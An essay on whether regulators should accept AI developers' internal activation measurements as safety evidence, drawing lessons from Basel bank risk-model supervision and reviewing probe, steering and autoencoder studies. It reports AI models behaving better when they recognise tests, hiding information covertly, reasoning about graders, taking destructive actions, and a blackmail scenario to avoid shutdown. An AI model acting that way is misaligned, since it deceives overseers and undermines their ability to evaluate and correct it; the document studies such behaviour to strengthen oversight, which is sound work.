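# Should regulators accept safety evidence computed from AI developers' own internal measurements? Lessons from bank risk models

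## The question, and why bank supervision bears on it

Developers of advanced AI increasingly support their safety claims with measurements from inside their AI models, alongside tests of behavior. A developer might report that it measured its AI model's internal activity and found no sign of deception. The overseer, the public body that decides whether such evidence suffices, can read the report but usually cannot repeat the measurement, because the developer holds the AI model and the data. It has to accept the result, discount it or set it aside. Bank supervisors have faced a similar choice since the mid-1990s, when they began to let large banks compute part of their capital requirements with their own risk models, or statistical models of possible losses.

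Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, used a measurement of this kind in its April 2026 assessment of the risk that Claude Mythos Preview would act against its developer's intentions. One difficulty was evaluation awareness, because an AI model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals related to this recognition and measured the effect on behaviour. If good behaviour had depended on recognising the test, the model should have behaved worse. It did cooperate modestly more often with misuse and with harmful standing instructions, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Anthropic combined this result with records of monitored use inside the company, which it treated as the main evidence, and concluded that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have undermined its assessment.

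The same document lists weak points. Anthropic had no direct evidence that suppressing the signals would reliably expose this sort of misbehaviour if it existed, and had not applied the method in its most realistic test set-ups. An outside overseer can weigh those admissions, but it cannot suppress a different set of signals, or suppress the same ones more strongly, to see whether the figure for deception changes.

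### Weights, activations and behaviour

A large AI model is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, by gradually adjusting them until the model's outputs fit a very large body of data. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so every user's request runs through the same ones. The request enters as a list of numbers. The first layer combines those numbers with its weights and passes the results to the second layer, and so on until the last layer produces the output. The intermediate results, called activations, differ for every input and disappear after the calculation unless someone records them.

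Anyone who holds an AI model's weights can run it on any input and record or change its activations during the run, whereas a customer using a chat window sees only text.

A model's activations are numbers with no labels to show what they represent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes current AI models as "grown" from data and computing power. Their internal structure comes from a fitting procedure, so developers have no blueprint showing what each part does. To turn thousands of unlabelled numbers into a statement such as "no sign of deception", a developer needs another tool. One is the probe, a small classifier that learns from examples to predict a property from activations. Another is steering, which adds or removes a direction in the activations to see how behaviour changes. Anthropic used steering to suppress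 test recognition. Both tools produce inferences that depend on the developer's choices of examples, layers and thresholds.

Behavioural tests are cheaper than internal measurements and outsiders can run them, so regulators need a reason to consider internal evidence. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) give the main one in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Suppose one AI model has a hidden objective and conceals it whenever it is tested, and another has no hidden objective. Both would behave the same way in tests, so more tests of the same kind would not tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu limit this argument to claims that something dangerous and concealable is absent. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as bounds on bias or on a specific capability.

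Internal readings might separate the two AI models, since their computations must differ somewhere. Some evidence suggests that readings pick up things the transcripts leave out. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the developer's published account of the AI model's tests), Anthropic reported that the AI model did not always say so when it recognized a test. The company's internal analyses also indicated that the AI model was "aware" that certain reckless actions were transgressive while it was taking them. How far the word "aware" is justified depends on how good the instruments are, which an outsider would want to check.

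That check is hard to arrange. It requires the weights, the activations and a set of examples that the developer kept out of the probe's training. Seth and Sankarapu say that independent verifiers have none of these under current rules. Seth and Sankarapu also do not think internal readings are mature enough to settle the high-stakes claims alone.

### Capital and value-at-risk

Bank capital is the difference between what a bank owns and what it owes. A bank with $100 of loans and securities, financed with $92 of deposits and other debt, has $8 of capital. If the assets lose $5, the shareholders absorb the loss and the depositors can still have their money back. If the assets lose $10, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. Capital is the part of the bank's funding that it has no obligation to repay, not a reserve of cash, as is sometimes thought.

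Capital of $8 is ample for short-term government debt but thin for speculative property loans, so a capital requirement should rise with risk. Otherwise, a bank could take more risk with the same capital, keep the extra return in good years, and leave part of the loss in a bad year to depositors or the public safety net.

The first Basel Accord, an international agreement of 1988, roughly tied the capital banks had to hold to the risk of their assets. It sorted assets into four groups, with minimum capital requirements of 0, 1.6, 4 and 8% of their value. The groups mainly reflected credit risk, the risk that a borrower fails to pay. During the 1990s large banks were also trading heavily in bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives, where the main danger is market risk, the risk that price changes reduce the value of a bank's holdings within days.

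Banks had already developed a measure for this, called value-at-risk or VaR. A portfolio's 99% VaR is the loss it should have only a 1% chance of exceeding over a given period. *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (Hendricks and Hirtle, 1997) collected figures from annual reports. Bankers Trust, a large American bank, reported an average one-day 99% VaR of $39 million for 1996. If the figure was right, the bank should have lost more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days in a year of 250. VaR does not measure how bad those days would be, so a loss of $40 million and a loss of $4 billion each count as one excess.

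A common way to compute VaR is to apply the price changes from each of the last 250 trading days to the bank's current positions and rank the 250 hypothetical results. The 99% VaR lies between the second-worst and third-worst results. The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are harder to obtain. They are a complete list of positions, a formula to value each one, and a decision about how far back to look, all of which are internal to the bank.

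### Why supervisors accepted the banks' own figures

The Basel Committee is a standing group of supervisors and central banks, which then came from twelve countries. In April 1993 it initially proposed that every bank compute its capital charge for market risk with the same formula instead of relying on these figures. The Basel Committee's *Proposal to issue a Supplement to the Basle Capital Accord* (1995) records that many banks objected, arguing that the trading risks of the largest firms had become too complex for a formula that simplified how different risks interact. The problem was worst for options, because their value does not move in proportion to the price of the underlying asset.

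The Basel Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) gives the fullest statement of the reasons for changing course. It reports the industry's complaints about the common formula. The industry said that the formula gave banks no credit for using the most accurate techniques, and so little incentive to improve them. It also said that the formula gave too little credit for diversification, since a bank whose positions tend to offset one another can lose less than the sum of its separate risks. Its third complaint was that the formula did not fit the banks' own systems, so they would have to pay to measure the same risk twice. The industry also claimed that banks' risk models were "far more accurate". The Committee added its own principle that regulation should avoid perverse incentives that hold back good risk management.

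It also ran a test in the second half of 1994, in which fifteen banks used their risk models on an identical portfolio of about 350 positions, all with a ten-day period and the 99% level. The results varied widely. Some of the variation came from ambiguities in how banks entered the portfolio and from differences in how they treated options. After accounting for these, slightly more than half of the results were reasonably close together, but the rest remained scattered. One cause was the length of the historical data the banks used, which ranged from a few months to several years.

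The Basel Committee called its study "sufficiently reassuring", which seems generous. A test like this can show that risk models disagree, but not which of them is right, because nobody knew the portfolio's true risk. The Committee's response is easier to defend. It let banks choose their basic method, where it had found no systematic difference, and fixed several of the settings that had made the results differ.

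The Basel Committee's *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) made the change official in January 1996. Banks could use the supervisors' formula (the standardised approach) or, with permission, their own risk models (the internal models approach). The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) gives the aim as "an explicit capital cushion" against price risk, and presents the internal models approach as a response to the industry's request. Banks using that approach had to compute VaR every day at the 99% level, for price moves over ten trading days, from at least one year of data. Their capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the last sixty business days.

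The rules let banks convert a one-day VaR to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16. That turns the $39 million in Bankers Trust's annual report into roughly $123 million. Three times that is about $370 million, more than nine times the reported figure.

Banks disliked the multiplier, and some told the Basel Committee that their risk models were precise enough not to need it. The Committee kept it, arguing that extreme price moves happen more often than the usual statistical assumptions allow, the past can be a poor guide, end-of-day figures miss risks that traders take during the day, and risk models handle exceptional events badly. Hendricks and Hirtle add a reason that would hold even for a perfect risk model. A ten-day loss with a probability of 1% occurs about once every four years, and a banking system in which firms used up their market-risk capital that often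 would be unstable. So supervisors based the capital requirement on the banks' own measurement but decided for themselves how much protection to add.

Supervisors had some reason to expect honest work from banks. The rules required banks to use the same risk models to run their trading business, and Hendricks and Hirtle thought this would bring management's interest in accuracy closer to the supervisor's. They also expected the capital requirement to change as a bank's risks changed.

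Another reason often given for relying on banks' own figures is that crude formulas encourage avoidance. The Committee's papers of 1995 and 1996 rest on the grounds above. The avoidance argument comes from Greenspan (1998), *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation*, a speech about loans that he gave as chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Under the 1988 rules every corporate loan needed 8% capital, but banks' own estimates of what such loans needed ran from under 1% to well over 30%. A bank therefore had good reason to package its very safe loans into securities and move them off its books, where the 8% no longer applied, and to keep the loans for which 8% was too little. Greenspan's example is a bank that looks strong by the official ratio because it holds 12% capital, even though its own analysis of its portfolio calls for 15%.

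He did not think all such avoidance was harmful. When a requirement far exceeded the real risk, avoiding it kept banks from abandoning sound business. He also did not think banks' risk models for loans were ready to replace the formula, and he expected that step to take much more time and work. He showed what is wrong with a crude rule, but not whether the regulated firm's own number is any better.

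### The two arrangements side by side

Some proposals for AI are already similar. Touzet and colleagues, whose survey of five industries includes finance, outline a system in which developers estimate the risks of their AI models, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with thresholds set beforehand.

The starting points differ most in what happens after the measurement. A bank's VaR for tomorrow can be compared with tomorrow's profit or loss. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* has supervisors count the days on which the loss was larger than the VaR. Depending on the count, they may do nothing, question the bank, raise its capital requirement or disallow the risk model.

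A developer has no such daily result against which to check a reading of deception. It can test its methods on a planted case, here an AI model that it has deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic had run four such exercises on its auditing process by April 2026, and the audit missed the planted problem in the most recent one. Other evidence comes from incidents, which occur at irregular intervals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", where the company had earlier said "very low". Anthropic changed the rating because it was more uncertain after disclosing incidents during cybersecurity tests, a reason it had already discussed in a risk report of August 2026.

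| | A bank's VaR under the internal models approach | A reading of an AI model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures | The bank, with a risk model that its supervisor has approved | The developer, with instruments of its own choosing |
| Who holds the data | The bank, which must show results and inputs to its supervisor on request | The developer; outside evaluators mostly see behaviour only |
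| What the number decides | The minimum capital for market risk, through a fixed formula | Part of a judgement that risk is low enough, with no fixed formula |
| What outcome can check it | Trading profit or loss, about 250 times a year | Planted cases and occasional incidents |
| What happens on failure | Questions, a higher capital requirement, or loss of permission | No agreed consequence; the developer may revise its own rating |

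## What activation-based evidence can show

An overseer who receives a deception reading needs to know how the developer obtained it and how often such readings are wrong. Developers can read activations with a probe or with a tool that turns them into text. They can also change activations, by steering or the related method of patching, and see how this affects the AI model's behaviour. Tests published in 2026 give a fair idea of how well most of these methods work.

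### Linear probes

Most probes are linear. At a given layer, the activations for one token (a word or a piece of a word) form a long list of numbers, h, often several thousand. The probe has its own list of weights, w, one for each activation, and a constant, b. Its score is

score = w·h + b

w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. With only three activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. The researcher chooses a threshold, and a response that scores above it raises an alarm.

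The researcher fits w and b to labelled examples. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues did this for deception in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and describe the steps in *Did you lie?* (2026). They put a factual statement after an instruction to be honest, and again after an instruction to deceive. They cut off the last five words and record the activations for the last five tokens that remain. Because the statement is the same both times, the probe must rely on something in the activations that varies with the instruction. To judge a new response, they average the score over its tokens. They set the threshold so that only 1% of answers to ordinary requests exceed it.

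Researchers often report a probe's accuracy as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Seth and Sankarapu cite the 2025 study as a leading example of what internal evidence can do. In that study's concealment scenarios, the probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate.

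Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published catch rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe averaging the token scores within each response, then setting the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses exceed it. The code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all responses. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold as described, the catch rate on the role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. An overseer relying on the first figure would expect the probe to miss one deceptive response in 25, when it misses more than one in four. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could change the catch rate a lot.

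### Lies that differ from the training examples

A larger problem is that a probe trained on one kind of lie may miss another. Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, to test this. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, written by four AI models whose weights anyone can download. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. On most of the datasets, probes trained on paired instructions did little better than guessing at the 1% threshold.

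In the hardest dataset, an AI model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it had been shown to know it. On Llama-3.3-70B, an AI model from Meta, the benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning that it usually gave honest answers a higher deception score than lies. A probe trained in the same way on a middle layer ranked the answers well, but none of the lies reached the 1% threshold.

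Al Zami and colleagues traced part of the problem to wording. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge. Sorting the replies by whether they deny knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations, so a detector can score well here without detecting lying. To remove that shortcut, the researchers compared only the 78 lies and 112 honest replies with exactly the same text, "I do not know the answer." They scored these replies with directions in the activations found by having AI models role-play deceptive and honest characters. At the middle layer, their main directions did no better on Llama than random directions.

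They had more success with a direction for knowledge. They gave each AI model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, and wrote the same denial into its reply every time. The direction was the average difference in activations between the two cases. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two AI models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. So activations sometimes hold information that the text lacks, though a method that extracts it from one AI model may not work on the next. Overall accuracy was still low. With the threshold set so that 1% of each dataset's own honest answers raised an alarm, the best result by any of the six detectors on any AI model was catching 47% of the lies.

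Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on AI models instructed to lie and on models trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.5. All the detectors tended to work better on the more capable of the 31 models instructed to lie. This is encouraging, because more capable models might be expected to hide lies better. But for the 2025 type of probe, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 on models trained to conceal a behaviour.

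A newer probe reads an AI model's activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?". Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The same probe had scored 0.85 when a model was instructed to adopt one of the hidden behaviours, so the researchers attribute the drop to training rather than to the behaviour itself. Training can weaken the signal a probe detects, even if researchers fit a new probe afterwards.

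The best detector in these tests was another AI model that read the written reasoning instead of the activations, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison is somewhat unfair to probes, because the researchers had kept only cases in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

### How often an alarm is right

Even the original 2025 figures would leave most alarms wrong if deception were rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses with 1% false positives, and an AI model gives one deceptive response in 10,000. Of a million responses, 100 are deceptive and 999,900 are honest. The probe flags 95 of the deceptive responses and 9,999 of the honest ones. The share of alarms that are right is

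95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

With the corrected catch rate of 73.2%, about 0.73% of alarms are right. The catch rate makes little difference here because nearly all alarms come from honest responses. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500.

The developer also could not tell from the total number of alarms whether any responses were deceptive. A million honest responses would produce about 10,000 alarms, give or take 100 or so by chance. If 100 of the million were deceptive, the expected number would be 10,094, which is within that variation.

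The probe would still be useful for choosing which responses to examine, though it would be a mistake to treat an alarm as a finding of deception. An alarm raises the chance that a response is deceptive from 0.01% to 0.94%. A reviewer who checks only the flagged responses reads about 1% of the material, which includes 95 of the 100 deceptive cases. But the reviewer needs a second, reliable way to tell whether a flagged response is deceptive, and there may not be one.

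### Steering and patching

A probe can find a pattern in activations that has no effect on what the AI model does. Steering tests for an effect by changing the pattern. A researcher collects pairs of texts, one with a property and one without it, subtracts the activations of the second from those of the first, and averages the differences. After scaling, the result is a direction, v. While the AI model writes its answer, the researcher replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

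h′ = h + cv

A positive c strengthens the direction and a negative c suppresses it. If the AI model's behaviour changes as a result, the direction affects behaviour. But it may not represent the property it is labelled with, since any large enough disturbance changes a model's output somehow.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested how far such labels can be trusted. Its main case was a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth, in Alibaba's AI model Qwen3-14B. The researchers compared this direction with 960 control directions, each scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated text by the same amount. A third of the controls were random, and another third were random within the range where activations vary most. For the rest, the researchers randomly swapped which text in the original pairs counted as having the property,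 which should scramble the label and change nothing else.

The real direction had a larger average effect than every random one. This common test is easy to pass because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to perpendicular to the one under study and so has little chance of producing the same effect. The real direction failed the standard the researchers had set in advance, because four of the 320 directions with swapped labels outperformed it. It also failed on consistency, since steering pushed the AI model the wrong way on at least seven of the 128 test items.

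The failure against the swapped labels is hard to interpret because some of the controls kept much of what they were supposed to remove. Luo and colleagues found that about a quarter of them still pointed largely the same way as the real direction, including all four that beat it. A direction that turns English text into French passed the full test in two AI models, so the standard can be met, although none of the passes held up when the researchers slightly loosened a statistical assumption. The evidence covers one main behaviour and a few AI models, which is too little to show that steering results are generally mislabelled, but a developer who reports one should also report what it was compared with.

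A direction's label can be a poor guide to what steering along it will do. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards negative emotions reduced them. Labels also call for caution when an intervention changes nothing. If a developer suppresses a direction labelled "evaluation awareness" and behaviour stays good, the awareness may not have mattered, or the direction may not have captured it.

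Patching replaces activations instead of adding to them. A researcher runs an AI model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as whether a message mentions a safety test, and saves the activations from the first run. During the second run, the researcher replaces the activations at one layer and token with the saved ones. If the answer changes to the one from the first run, those activations carried information that the model used. Repeating this at other layers and tokens shows where the information affects the answer.

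Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to have patching results as well as probes and comparisons from before and after training. Patching is good for answering a narrow causal question, but it needs a carefully matched pair of inputs, and the answer applies only to that pair. A lack of effect is again ambiguous, because an AI model may carry the same information by another route that the researcher did not patch.

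### Tools that put activations into words

A researcher must already have a property in mind to build a probe or a steering direction, but a natural language autoencoder can describe an activation without one. The method, explained in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses two altered copies of the AI model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that text alone. An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into components from a learned dictionary. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, people must then inspect and label the components, whereas the newer tool's output is already in ordinary English.

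Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give the technical details. They first train both copies on summaries of text, because otherwise the verbaliser writes nonsense. Then they train the pair to make the reconstruction error as small as possible. Their measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

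FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time and 1 is a perfect copy.

This score does not directly reward true descriptions. The tools make many false claims about the text that the AI model was reading. One description of a short poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the input. Claims were more often right when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens, so Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for repeated themes. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no comparable record for checking claims about the AI model's reasoning.

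Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a way around this in one experiment. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, in instructions that also mentioned a reward for even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered Claude with the difference. Claude became much more likely to give an odd number. If the descriptions had been pure invention, editing them should not have changed its behaviour this way. In a similar experiment with a rhyme, the edit succeeded only about half the time.

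Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a broader set of tests on Qwen3-8B, a small AI model. Qwen3-8B could identify the historical period of a book or a writer's native language better from the tool's descriptions than from the text itself, so the tool had recovered information that the model held but could not readily report. But with further training, performance on some tests fell while the reconstruction score (FVE) kept rising. The figure that is easiest for a developer to report can therefore improve while the tool becomes less useful for an audit.

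The tool also did not get better, with more training or an improved design, at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Showing this requires information about what the AI model would have done without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about such alternatives, and cite another study in which several activation-based tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. This matters for evaluation awareness because an overseer wants to know whether an AI model would have behaved worse if it had not recognised a test, and a description of its activations can at best show that it recognised the test.

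The method has a better record as a source of leads. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the difference between an original AI model and a version trained to conceal a word, and recovered the word in most cases. In a test case planted by Anthropic, auditors found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time without it.

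### Evaluation awareness in developers' results

Developers have published more activation-based evidence on evaluation awareness than on any other property. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured it in Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, produced a description for each token, and counted the transcript as aware if any description indicated a test. Two researchers checked 186 of the automatic judgements by hand and agreed with 97% of them. On ten of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness, and on seven of those ten the AI model never mentioned a test in what it wrote.

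Anthropic reports that the descriptions indicated awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In ordinary use of its chat service, the rate was under 1%. This difference between tests and real use is good evidence that the measurement picks up something relevant. The measured rate also moved in the expected direction when researchers steered towards or away from awareness, and tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to look more realistic.

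The percentages can understate how often an AI model is aware of being tested. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the tool detected this awareness less often than the model openly stated it, probably because 50 random tokens from a long response can easily miss the relevant passage. Sampling 100 tokens instead could raise the count but not lower it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the percentages to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

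For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used probes as well as a verbaliser. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, reports that 6.5% of conversation turns showed only unspoken awareness of being tested, 0.8% only spoken awareness, 0.3% both and 83.0% neither, while 9.4% were unclear. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, cites the first two figures. The unclear group is larger than the 6.5% group, so classifying those turns more strictly or loosely could change the result more than any other choice.

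The figure is higher when counted by transcript instead of by turn. remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*, a company's commentary on the same system card, reports unspoken awareness in about 29% of transcripts. This is compatible with the 6.5% figure, because a transcript has many turns and is counted if any one of them shows awareness. If every turn had an independent 6.5% chance, a five-turn conversation would have a chance of 1 − 0.935⁵, or about 29%. Real turns are not independent, but the calculation shows how both figures can describe the same AI model.

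Later AI models have shown a related awareness that they are being graded. Bazzani and Mossing report that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. According to a marketing firm's review of the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 (Digital Applied, 2026), the model showed hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the risk of gaming the grader was high. These environments were chosen for their risk, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use. Evidence from other developers mostly concerns awareness that models put into words. According to Apollo Research, the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark describe models that speculated openly about being in a test.

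Whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is a separate question, and the clearest evidence comes from an experiment on written reasoning instead of activations. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, took covert actions such as hiding relevant information. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves and the rate moved as expected in both cases, this is fairly strong evidence that awareness of being tested made o3 behave better. An evaluator who saw only the 13.2% would have underestimated the rate without that awareness by almost half.

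Steering attempts the same thing when the awareness is unspoken, as in Anthropic's test on Mythos Preview. Anthropic also suppressed directions for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, which it had found by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that did not. Apollo Research reports some increase in certain forms of misaligned behaviour there too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later re-examined the transcripts from nine alignment evaluations. On three of them, both spoken and unspoken awareness fell steadily as the suppression grew stronger, so the steering affected its intended target. On the other six, there was almost no measurable awareness before suppression, so unchanged behaviour there is weak evidence of what happens when an AI model stops recognising a test.

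### Present, rarer or absent

The weight such evidence deserves depends on the claim a developer uses it to support. The easiest claim to support is that a property is present. One good case can establish this, and the activation reading only has to lead to something that people can confirm by other means. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of the activations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the answer began. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. If the descriptions had been wrong, the researchers would have lost little more than some time. Activation-based evidence can already support claims of presence if a second method confirms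 them. Given the base rates above, a single probe alarm is not enough to show that a rare property is present.

A claim that a property has become rarer is harder to support. Let p be the share of deceptive responses, t the probe's catch rate and f its false-positive rate. The expected share of responses that raise an alarm is

tp + f(1 − p)

With t = 95% and f = 1%, a fall in deception from 2% to 1% of responses lowers the alarm rate from 2.88% to 1.94%. But the alarm rate would fall by the same amount if deception stayed at 2% and the catch rate, t, dropped to 48%. The results of Cooney and colleagues make a drop of that size quite plausible after training. A developer who reports fewer alarms therefore also has to show that the probe catches known lies in the new AI model about as often as it did in the old one. The developer must also use the same inputs and the same unit for both models,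 because a switch from transcripts to turns could look like progress. If these conditions are met, a comparison can provide meaningful evidence, at least for properties common enough to stand out from the false alarms.

A developer who reports an absence of deception is making a stronger claim than bank supervisors ever required from a risk model. The developer has to rule out cases that nobody has seen, while a bank's value-at-risk (VaR) estimate allows for larger losses on some days.

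How much an overseer can learn when a probe raises no alarm depends on the probe's miss rate. In the earlier example, 5 of the 989,906 responses that raise no alarm are deceptive, or about one in 198,000. That is about a twentieth of the original rate of one in 10,000. Suppose instead that the AI model's lies are of a type on which the probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.52. If the false-positive rate is still 1%, the probe catches only about 5% of them. The unflagged responses then contain 95 lies, or about one in 10,400, so the overseer learns almost nothing from the absence of an alarm, even though the probe's output looks much the same in both cases.

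Cooney and colleagues consider what a developer would need to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this AI model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control". The developer would need a measured miss rate and a reason to think that the rate also holds for a highly capable AI model that is lying strategically. Researchers have no confirmed examples of such a model to test on. Cooney and colleagues conclude that claims this strong are well out of reach, but that lie detectors could plausibly play a more modest role alongside other auditing tools. For now, a developer can truthfully report that a probe with a stated catch rate on stated kinds of lie raised no more alarms than it would on honest text. To conclude that there was no deception, an overseer would have to assume that the probe would also have caught any other kind of lie, and the benchmark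 results give little reason to think so.

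## Approval before a measurement counts

A bank needs its supervisor's permission before it can use its own risk model to set its capital, and most of the conditions concern the bank's organisation and records rather than its statistics. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* sets out the current conditions. RWA, or risk-weighted assets, are a bank's assets adjusted for their riskiness, and the bank's minimum capital is a percentage of their total. The capital calculation now uses expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond the VaR, but supervisors still use VaR to test risk models.

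### What a bank has to show

The Basel Committee divides the work among three groups. Traders take the positions. A risk control unit, independent of the traders, designs the risk model and reports on its output every day. A third unit, separate from the designers, validates the model at the start and at least once a year afterwards. Traders gain if their positions look less risky than they are, and designers are badly placed to find fault with their own work.

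The validators test whether the risk model's assumptions understate risk. They also run the risk model on hypothetical portfolios with a known feature, such as a heavy concentration in a few issuers, to see whether it detects that feature. This is like testing a probe on planted cases, since the testers know beforehand what the measurement should detect. Supervisors or external auditors then check the validators' work and can ask for the risk model's specifications, parameters and inputs.

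A bank must also use the risk model, or something close to it, in its own business, which gives it a reason to keep the model accurate. In 1996 the Basel Committee expected a single model to serve both the business and the capital calculation. It now accepts two versions but expects them to share a core design and cover the same risk factors, which are the prices and rates that affect the value of the bank's positions.

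The data have to meet standards too. At least once a year, an independent review must check whether the data sources are consistent, timely, reliable and independent, and whether the list of positions is complete. Each risk factor also needs enough real prices, either from actual transactions or from quotes at which the bank could trade. If a risk factor has too few, the bank must leave it out of the main calculation and hold capital for it under a separate, stressed calculation. The Committee does not allow banks to use risk models for securitised products.

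The bank then needs a track record. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* calls for a year of results from backtesting and from an attribution test, which compares the profits and losses that the risk model predicts with those from the bank's own valuation systems. The supervisor can also insist on a period of live testing before the risk model counts.

Even then, permission covers only particular trading desks, groups of traders who follow a defined strategy. The bank nominates desks in writing, with reasons. It must not leave a desk out because the standardised approach would require less capital there. Suppose desk A needs 10 units of capital under the standardised approach and 6 under the risk model, while desk B needs 5 and 8 respectively. The total is 15 under the standardised approach and 14 under the risk model, but a bank that could choose the lower figure for each desk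 would hold only 11. The bank must wait at least a year before it can nominate a desk it left out.

### What inspectors found behind the permissions

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has checked whether banks with permission to use their own models meet such conditions. By then, these banks also used risk models for loans. Between 2016 and 2021, the ECB organised 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. According to its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), the inspectors recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 30% of them severe. They made at least one severe finding about the VaR method in around 60% of the market-risk investigations.

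Many of the errors were of a kind that only someone who goes through the calculation will notice. The ECB gives a hypothetical example of one that its inspectors met several times. A bank's loan book grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years, while the yearly default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The rules call for the average of the seven yearly rates, which is 3.1%. Some banks instead divided all the defaults by the sum of the yearly borrower counts:

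280 / 10,300 ≈ 2.7%

Pooling the default figures from all years, instead of first averaging them within each year, gives the recent good years the most weight and understates the default rate by more than a tenth. The threshold error in the 2025 deception probe's code also came from pooling figures that should first have been averaged in groups.

The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their risk models, though often with restrictions. Of its 253 decisions, issued or in preparation, 74% limited how a bank could use a risk model or adjusted the model's results. These limits and adjustments, together with model changes the ECB approved during the process, raised the risk-weighted assets in question by an estimated 12%, or €275 billion. The banks' core capital ratios fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

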